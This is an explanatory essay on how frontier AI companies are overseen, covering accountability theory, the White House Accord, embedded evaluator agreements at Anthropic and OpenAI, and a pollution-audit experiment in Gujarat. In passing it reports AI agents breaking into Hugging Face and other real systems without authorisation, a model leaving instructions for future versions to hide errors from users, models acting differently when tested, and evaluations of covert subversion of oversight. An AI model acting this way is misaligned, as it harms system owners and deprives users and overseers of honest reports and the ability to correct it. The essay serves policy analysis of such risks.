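# Democratic and international oversight of AI companies, and how it differs from audits the companies run themselves

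## What it means to hold an AI company to account

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They are usually called frontier developers. Their models write software, operate computers and help with research, and some of the same skills would help someone hack a company or build a biological weapon. So far the developers have mostly tested their own models and decided for themselves when to release them, with outside researchers helping on terms the companies largely set. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that, as of September 2026, no law in force required developers to let outsiders evaluate their models. The European Union's AI Act only recommends it.

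Oversight means continuing outside supervision of a company, backed by some power to obtain information and have faults corrected. Almost everyone in the debate claims to want oversight, "accountability" or "independent audits". The companies and their critics use the same terms, so it helps to define them first.

### The parts of accountability

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, wrote in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that accountability is a concept "no one can be against", and he thought this had made it nearly useless for analysis. He therefore defined it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a single journalist.

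Bovens insisted on the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is merely providing information. A company that publishes a safety report is being transparent, which a forum needs, but no one is required to read the report or able to make the company answer questions about it. Control also differs from accountability, because a company that takes orders from a government may never have to explain itself to anyone.

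Bovens was writing about public officials in the European Union. Later work applies his scheme to AI with little change. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats developers as the actor and courts, supervisors and auditors as the forum, and includes fines among the consequences. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds the condition that the accountability relation holds only if every element is present.

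Suppose that a month before release, a company finds that its new model can break into the computer networks of ordinary hospitals without human help. The table shows what happens next under a regulator with statutory powers and under a reviewer whom the company hires.

| Element | Regulator under a statute | Reviewer the company picks |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | The law requires the company to report the finding | The company decides whether to tell anyone |
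| Account | The company hands over its test results and its reasons for trusting its safeguards | The company hands over what the contract covers |
| Questioning | The regulator demands records and interviews staff of its own choosing | The reviewer talks to staff whom the company has approved |
| Judgement | The regulator decides whether the safeguards meet a public standard | The reviewer gives an opinion within the agreed scope |
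| Consequences | The regulator can fine the company or delay the release | The company decides what follows, including whether to release |

The company-run audits in the right-hand column are weak at every step, but especially at the first and last, obligation and consequences. Bovens accepts that an obligation can be self-imposed, and gives voluntary audits as an example. He also counts bad publicity as a consequence, so a reviewer who is free to publish a damning report provides a weak form of accountability to the public. If the report goes only to the company, which then does as it likes, the reviewer is just an adviser.

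Outside assessors are also limited in how far they can question a company. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the company's Astra model before release. It got four, according to NPR's account of SecureBio's disclosure. Under the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases the company approves each member of the assessing team and can choose which employees they meet. OpenAI replied, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that assessors can ask to speak to others. However, the assessors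 have no way to insist on those meetings if OpenAI refuses.

Bovens names three purposes for accountability: democratic control, a check on abuses of power, and learning. Company-run reviews can still serve the third well. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, will look for undesired behaviour in models during training, and OpenAI's own researchers are the "primary audience" for its work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise says one use of outside assessors is to add capacity to the developer's own testing. The company still decides what to do with what it learns.

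A defendant in court, by comparison, cannot choose the judge or narrow the complaint to suit itself. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The case has all of Bovens's elements, whatever becomes of the allegations. But a lawsuit usually comes after the damage. Bovens answers that actors behave differently when they expect to face a forum later. He also counts a veto over the actor's decision as a possible consequence, and that is the consequence that matters in the hospital case.

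### Evaluation, audit and oversight

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. In the hospital case, testers might have the model attack copies of hospital networks and record how often it gets in. An audit checks a company's practices or claims against a stated standard and reports a conclusion. The auditor would ask whether the company ran the tests that its safety policy promises and whether the safeguards work as the company claims. Evaluation results may be part of the audit's evidence. Oversight continues after the report. The overseer checks again when the company changes the model and has some means of getting faults fixed.

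Alex Mallen of the research nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that evaluation results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the settings in which it was tested. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly notice when they are being tested and behave accordingly. Testing a finished model can also miss the danger. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to work inside companies as an evaluator, but the argument holds regardless.

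Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the fullest proposal for private audits of AI companies in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They concede that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, so they want continuous monitoring alongside periodic audits.

Reviews also differ by who does them. In first-party review, the company checks itself. A second party has a business tie to the company, such as a customer inspecting a supplier or a consultant the company has hired. A third party is supposed to be independent of both, but writers disagree about how independent it must be. Deb Raji, a researcher on algorithmic accountability whose proposal appears in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), says third-party auditors have no contract with the company and often represent the people a system may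 hurt. Brundage and colleagues use the term for outside auditors who work inside a company under agreed terms of access. The four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI would not qualify under Raji's definition. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) treats "third-party assessment" as a loose name for a family of related practices, which is probably the safest way to understand the term.

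An outside review is still a company-run audit if the company chooses the reviewer, the scope, the access or the conditions of publication. This is true even if the reviewer is scrupulous, or is an embedded evaluator, meaning an outsider who works inside the company for a sustained period with access to its internal systems and staff. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the companies, and take no payment that depends on their findings. Conditions like these protect the honesty of the findings, but accountability also requires someone who can act on them.

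A formally independent overseer can also be captured, meaning that it drifts towards serving the interests of those it oversees, even without bribery. METR, a leading evaluation nonprofit, has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, that some of the people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff, and that its access to unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points to shared funders and to people who move between evaluators and AI companies. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, one of the organisations he criticises, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Such ties are grounds for suspicion but fall well short of proof. They are also hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and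 on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies.

### Democratic and international authority

Authority over a company is democratic when it can be traced through law to voters, who can take it away. Bovens describes a chain in which voters delegate power to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants and agencies. Each group answers to the one that gave it power, and citizens can vote the government out. Inspectors and audit offices are slightly outside this chain. They often cannot enforce anything themselves, but most report to a minister or a parliament that can.

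The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the United States House of Representatives, would create authority of this sort. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) says the bill would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that check developers' work. The bill's prospects changed when Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. More than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that one of the bill's two authors was rewriting it and might go ahead without the other, a Republican. If some version passes, companies will face review ordered by a legislature, and a later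 legislature can tighten or repeal the requirement.

People in Nairobi have no vote in any of this, although the model in the example could break into a hospital's network there as easily as into one in Ohio. Oversight is international when authority or checks reach beyond the company's home state, whether or not it is democratic. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested American companies' models before release, but American voters can't remove the government behind it, as British voters can. Bovens found that the European Union's agencies also work across borders with a very indirect link to elected bodies, although the EU's court, ombudsman and anti-fraud office all watch them. OpenAI's contracts with its assessors are neither international nor democratic oversight, whereas a treaty that elected parliaments ratify, and can leave, would be both, though any single voter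 would have little influence over it.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024), in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, starts from the principle that people who use an activity, take part in it or feel its effects should control it. This would seem to give people abroad a say, including those at the Nairobi hospital. He does not fully accept this conclusion, because states are very unlikely to give votes to non-citizens and remain the main means of enforcing law. He admits that this fits badly with a technology whose influence crosses borders, and regards it as a tension to manage.

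He also argues that experts in standards bodies and professional circles can debate whether a system is fair or safe enough, but their procedures rarely address whether anyone should use AI at all for a given purpose, such as child protection. Democratic authority includes the power to set the standards that auditors take as given.

### The case for outside control, and the case against haste

The argument for outside control begins with who is harmed when something goes wrong. If the model breaks into a hospital's systems, the hospital and its patients bear the loss. The patients may never have bought anything from the developer or owned shares in it, so they can't respond by leaving as customers or selling as shareholders. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) interprets Bovens's scheme in a similar way, holding that suffering harm through someone's blameworthy action is almost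 always enough to earn a place in the forum, the group to which that person must answer.

The company also holds the information, and Brundage and colleagues note that public material rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Inside the company, safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their work or sign off early so that a product ships on time. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that skips rigorous testing can make similar claims for less money. A voluntary scheme is therefore likely to miss the companies that most need checking. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have a stake in private auditing, the remedy they favour. This is more a reason to doubt their remedy than their account of the problem.

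The same paper gives one reason to go slowly. It recommends private auditors partly because governments alone would probably lack the expertise, capacity and agility for the job. Evaluation itself is a harder, underlying problem. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that evaluations are getting less accurate as systems become more complex. A law that fixed today's tests in place could leave companies passing the wrong tests for years.

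The other worry is state power. Bogiatzis-Gibbons, who favours democratic control, documents how governments tend to conduct surveillance outside the law, and warns that AI could greatly expand it. Elections may not protect an unpopular minority if both main parties approve of spying on it. Politicians can also put pressure on companies without following any formal procedure. Lau and colleagues recount that in November 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia reinstated its chief executive after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed its directors to do so. In Bovens's terms, this was an attempt at control in which no one gave an account of their actions.

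These objections are more about how to design an overseer than whether to have one. Governments can hire or license experts, and an expert body can investigate while an elected one decides how to respond, much as audit offices already work with parliaments. Bogiatzis-Gibbons adds that the experts should compete, since a single group of advisers could capture the people it advises. He also proposes a supervisory authority independent of the executive to guard against abuse by the state. The weakness of the tests is harder to fix, because changing the overseer does not improve a poor evaluation, and companies face the same difficulty when they judge themselves.

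### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Many admissions of similar behaviour followed, and agents from more than one laboratory were found to have reached real systems without authorisation. The companies then offered outside review. Anthropic announced that it would host embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", and six companies signed the White House Accord, which is voluntary and includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI signed its four agreements on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed them because nobody was forcing the company to act, but said they did not meet Altman's promise.

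## How the companies' own audit schemes work

Outsiders were testing frontier models long before the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has let independent groups try early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of deception, hacking, laboratory planning and long autonomous tasks. Until recently, outsiders often tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research considers that too late to have caught the behaviour behind the attack.

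METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered whole companies rather than single models. The participating companies shared their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each company a private report, then wrote a public version after the companies approved which non-public details could be published. The assessment still relied on what each company provided.

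In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories. He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control" (quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets*). Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators access like an employee's. Days later the company said assessors should have "editorial independence".

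The two companies had promised both access and freedom to publish. OpenAI's September statement also included qualifications that became important later. OpenAI wanted laboratories and assessors to agree on scope and access before any testing, and laboratories to be able to protect sensitive information.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is one page of text and a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the executives as Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk. They committed their companies to four layers of checks:

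1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use. The accord singles out cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
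4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders, and makes sure the company deals with what they have found.

This is ordinary corporate risk management. National Law Review, a legal publication, points out that banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies already use similar arrangements, and that the board committee could help when managers want to release a model despite unresolved risks. In the hospital example, the first layer should detect that the model can break into hospital networks, and the fourth should bring that finding to directors who do not run the product team. However, the accord does not specify what the directors must do next.

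The third layer is also weaker than it looks because "as intended" refers to the company's own intentions. If a company designs its controls to catch only the crudest hacking, an auditor can truthfully report that they work as intended.

The accord is about independent audits, but it doesn't define independence, set qualifications for auditors, specify a testing method or require anyone to publish the results. The government neither picks nor approves the auditor, no federal agency supervises compliance, and there are no penalties. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they will write much of the standard used to review them.

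Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a developer could hire a firm that helped design the controls it now assesses, agree on a narrow scope with it and receive a favourable report that customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Another developer could pay for a much more thorough review, and both would have met the same commitment. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from the stricter qualifications she wants, but anyone can see the gap by reading the accord.

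Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Under the text, the four layers could later become law. According to National Law Review, the accord may matter more as a model for legislation than as a commitment, with a government setting minimum standards for auditors and leaving the technical detail to companies and evaluators. Until such legislation passes, the accord's practical effect depends on the contracts each company signs.

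### The negotiations over publication

Two people familiar with the contract talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish, less than a month after their leaders had promised the opposite. One of the sources said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on.

Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed parts of the Reuters account. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It said it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators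 may disclose any major redactions. Neither reply rules out what the sources described, but the sources were anonymous and Reuters did not name the evaluators.

The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Under one proposal, company employees would have watched the evaluators work. Another would have stopped an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at a second at the same time. The risk of leaks is real, and METR itself disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

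The information a company wants to keep secret is often also evidence about its risks. For example, competitors would like to know how a developer rewards its model during training, and an auditor looking for the cause of bad behaviour would have an obvious reason to look there too. A broad right to protect secrets can therefore let a company remove the most important parts of an audit report.

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that a company can have some influence on an outside report without a veto, even when relations are good. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said they had removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, and they praised the access they eventually got. They also admitted that, in drafting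 and redacting, they had considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic published its terms for evaluators on 15 October. According to Reuters, evaluators in the lowest of three tiers investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may redact passages and the evaluators may publicly challenge the redactions. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

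METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). METR can assess the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up any veto over the findings. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing what the passage contained.

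The embedded team has much more access than METR had in an earlier review of part of an Anthropic risk report. For that review, METR received five passages that the public version left out, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk*, 2026). The embedded team can look for things that nobody thought to put in a document.

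Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits to METR, but UA.News lists the same three as categories that Anthropic may remove from a report. The difference matters because an evaluator can tell the public whether a removal weakens the report only if it has seen the removed material.

Amodei's promise of publication without editorial control does not cover every reviewer. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and cannot publish without the company's approval. Anthropic's explanation about new partners does not fit SecureBio well, because SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review. That gives SecureBio a reason to please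 the company it is reviewing, even if it never acts on that reason.

Anthropic's other partnerships are at an early stage. In September it named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, before the two companies had settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. Anthropic is also in talks with Hugging Face.

Anthropic compares its scheme to placing permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison is unfavorable to Anthropic. Large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and draw on decades of practice, while six people with employee-level access also have an employee's volume of documents to read. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping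 up. He made this prediction the day after the announcement, based on his experience of other audits. Even a larger METR team could only publish its findings, whereas bank examiners report to a regulator.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI divided its assessments by subject. The table combines information about their terms from OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors and press reports.

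| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour | Six people for four months, on agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | Saved versions of a model from during training, records of its work on tasks, monitoring records | One training run |
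| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating to earn rewards | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems, which it studies with its own tools | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

While training its GPT-5.6 Sol model, OpenAI found that the model had begun to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo Research is looking for this kind of subversion. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it.

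OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unflattering. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential material, even the evidence behind a conclusion. This could make it hard for others to check how Apollo reached its conclusions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

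The most unusual rule bars Apollo from publishing what staff tell it without confirmation. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week during training. Before publishing this, Apollo must either verify it independently, perhaps from the system's logs, or get a formal attestation from OpenAI that it is true. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to Apollo's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz.

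The rule makes some sense, because employees can be mistaken and a rumour in a safety report could do real damage. But it works badly for information that leaves no record, such as pressure from a manager to finish a safety test early. Apollo can suggest names for OpenAI's list of approved employees. Boise State Public Radio reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation. Under these terms, employees have no way to raise a concern quietly.

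METR's agreement with OpenAI lets it set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only for the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than METR proposed. The two have agreed only provisionally on a further assessment of whether OpenAI's monitors recognise dangerous behaviour. At Anthropic, METR can examine the company's risks and practices in general.

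Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises findings for both the company and the public. The group's on-site work covers the quality of OpenAI's tests. Infobae reports that Transluce also plans to study, in 2027, how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release. This study may be the most useful for accountability, since good tests achieve little if the company releases models that do badly on them.

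### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had dismissed, called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

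OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible but notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

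The assessors have since largely agreed with the critics. Apollo initially called the pilot an ambitious first step. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying the limits were too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Transluce also said its access was not comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but its account agrees with the terms published in November.

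On this evidence OpenAI has not kept the promise so far, since employees do not normally need permission to speak to most of their colleagues. The agreements may well satisfy the accord, but only because the accord does not specify what an evaluator must be able to see.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI made the same commitment at the White House, but none appears to have published terms for embedded evaluators by early December 2026. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* does include a May 2026 assessment of Meta's Muse Spark model, which covered sabotage, covert action and attempts to undermine oversight. xAI has given METR access to its models and free use of them, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But the partnerships in METR's list of assessments, which runs from March 2023 to September 2026, are all for models made by OpenAI or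 Anthropic.

METR has also assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. It could do so because anyone can download the models. With a closed model, outsiders can test the released product, but they need the developer's consent to study its training or its use inside the company. A developer can avoid that scrutiny by withholding consent. Meta has disclosed an incident in which its models reached beyond their test environment, so outside review is needed at more than the two companies that have arranged it.

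### The case for voluntary schemes

METR's staff were working inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei proposed the idea. Legislatures rarely act that quickly, and a detailed statute might be out of date before it took effect. Contracts are also easy to improve. Anthropic appeared to change its position on publication within three days in October, and OpenAI can widen its next round of assessments without asking anyone.

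But companies can weaken their promises just as quickly. The agreements that fell short of Altman's pledge came nine weeks after it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes an older example. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of risk, including the warning signs to test for, by the time its models reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025, its policy had general thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed tests. Anthropic said a 2024 revision had superseded the original policy. It may have had good reasons for the revision, but nobody outside the company had to approve it.

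Expertise is probably the best argument for these schemes. The companies understand their systems better than any regulator, and the groups they have invited are among the few able to follow the technology. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, for example, produced evidence that models behave differently when they detect a test, which a government inspector working from a checklist might well have missed.

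However, skilled evaluators can only find problems in what they have access to. OpenAI chose the training run that METR will examine, and Apollo has complained about scope. There are also too few evaluators. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they left a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones reported that one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. A public body could commission the same experts, give them more staff and let them choose their own questions.

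Supporters can also argue, probably with some justification, that people speak more openly to a researcher working beside them than to an official who might fine their employer. Anthropic's arrangement with METR relies on this. A company that expects a penalty will send a lawyer to the meeting, and evaluators may learn less. During the Hugging Face investigation, no regulator forced OpenAI to cooperate, but it extended a two-day visit to six days and supplied a more complete set of transcripts after the investigators pointed out gaps.

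But informal access also makes evaluators cautious. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. METR and Redwood's admission about how they drafted their report supports her claim. OpenAI's approved lists and attestation rule also remove much of the openness that is supposed to justify a voluntary scheme. Anthropic's terms are better on this point, and METR's first report from inside the company will be a useful test of how frank an evaluator can be when the company has invited it in.

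Finally, a voluntary scheme creates no new agency that a government could use for surveillance or to punish companies it dislikes. People who distrust the state have reason to value this, as does an administration that wants companies to police themselves. But the White House can still put informal pressure on the companies. The president convened them, signed the accord alongside them and declared it morally binding, and no statute defines what he can demand of them or gives them a right of appeal. The public, meanwhile, has no enforceable claim on the companies under the accord. If a signatory dismissed its evaluators, it might breach its contract with them, but the accord gives no agency the job of responding.

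## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators, and Anthropic pays one of them. Most auditing works this way. Companies hire the accountants who check their books, and many borrowers pay the agencies that rate their debt. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. An auditor who wants to keep a client therefore has a reason to go easy on it. How strong that reason is depends on a few numbers that a law or a contract can change.

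### How a false pass can pay

Suppose an auditor expects to earn $500,000 in future fees from an AI company, and discovers that the safeguards meant to stop the company's model from breaking into hospital networks do not work. If the auditor reports this, there is a 60 per cent chance that the company will hire someone else from now on, an expected loss of $300,000. If it falsely passes the safeguards, there is a 5 per cent chance that it will be caught and have to pay a $2 million penalty, an expected loss of $100,000, which is $200,000 less than it expects to lose by reporting the failure.

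The table shows how two reforms change the figures. Under random assignment, an outside body picks and pays the auditor, regardless of what the auditor reported last time. Under re-checks, a second team repeats some of the auditor's work, which raises the chance of catching a false pass to 20 per cent.

| Arrangement | Expected cost of honesty | Expected cost of a false pass | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
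| Company picks and pays, few re-checks | $300,000 | $100,000 | False pass, by $200,000 |
| Random assignment, few re-checks | $0 | $100,000 | Honesty, by $100,000 |
| Company picks and pays, more re-checks | $300,000 | $400,000 | Honesty, by $100,000 |
| Random assignment and more re-checks | $0 | $400,000 | Honesty, by $400,000 |

If the company still picks the auditor, the auditor does better financially by being honest once the chance of detecting dishonesty passes 15 per cent. A regulator could instead leave the chance of detection at 5 per cent and raise the penalty above $6 million, but a small evaluator would go bankrupt before it paid that much, so part of the penalty would not deter it.

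In theory, either reform is enough, but the two work better together. With random assignment alone, the company could still buy a false pass with a bribe of a little over $100,000. Adding re-checks would raise the necessary bribe to more than $400,000.

Real auditors don't behave quite like this. Some would report the truth even if they lost money by it, and a reputation for accuracy can attract clients. Others may bias their findings without meaning to. Bazerman, Loewenstein and others argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If that is right, changing the incentives might achieve little. Duflo and colleagues, who cite this work, tested whether changing the incentives works on auditors who measured pollution in India.

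### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute. An audit firm visits the plant in three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The court foresaw conflicts of interest, so it barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify a firm that filed false reports. But the plants still chose and paid the firms.

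The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants under this system said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $480 at the time, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At the lower price, some auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for some plants. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly put 233 plants under new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

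- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

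Towards the end of the second year, the colleges re-measured a sample of plants under the old rules. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust in chimney gases), but the colleges found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to raise suspicion. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

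The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some false reporting continued, since 39 per cent of the auditors' particulate readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the colleges' readings. Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants that had not hired them. This makes it unlikely that the new rules had simply attracted more honest auditors, and suggests that auditors can be impartial when they have reason to be.

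Plants under the new rules then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). Almost all of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest audits changed how plants behaved where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70 per cent of the time when a plant exceeded ten times the limit, but less than 10 per cent of the time when a plant was only slightly over.

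The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the change in reporting. Part of the fall comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings. They thought those readings were genuine because the plants had long records of violations.

The experiment cannot show which of the four reforms caused the results, because it tested them all together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, and auditors whose readings the colleges had recently checked became more accurate even at plants under the old rules, which suggests that the payments and the checks each had some effect. But the researchers did not randomise either of these, so the evidence is weaker than for the four reforms combined. They doubt that the reforms would work well separately. Without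 re-checks, auditors could take the higher fee and keep reporting as before, and without random assignment, a lenient auditor would still win repeat business.

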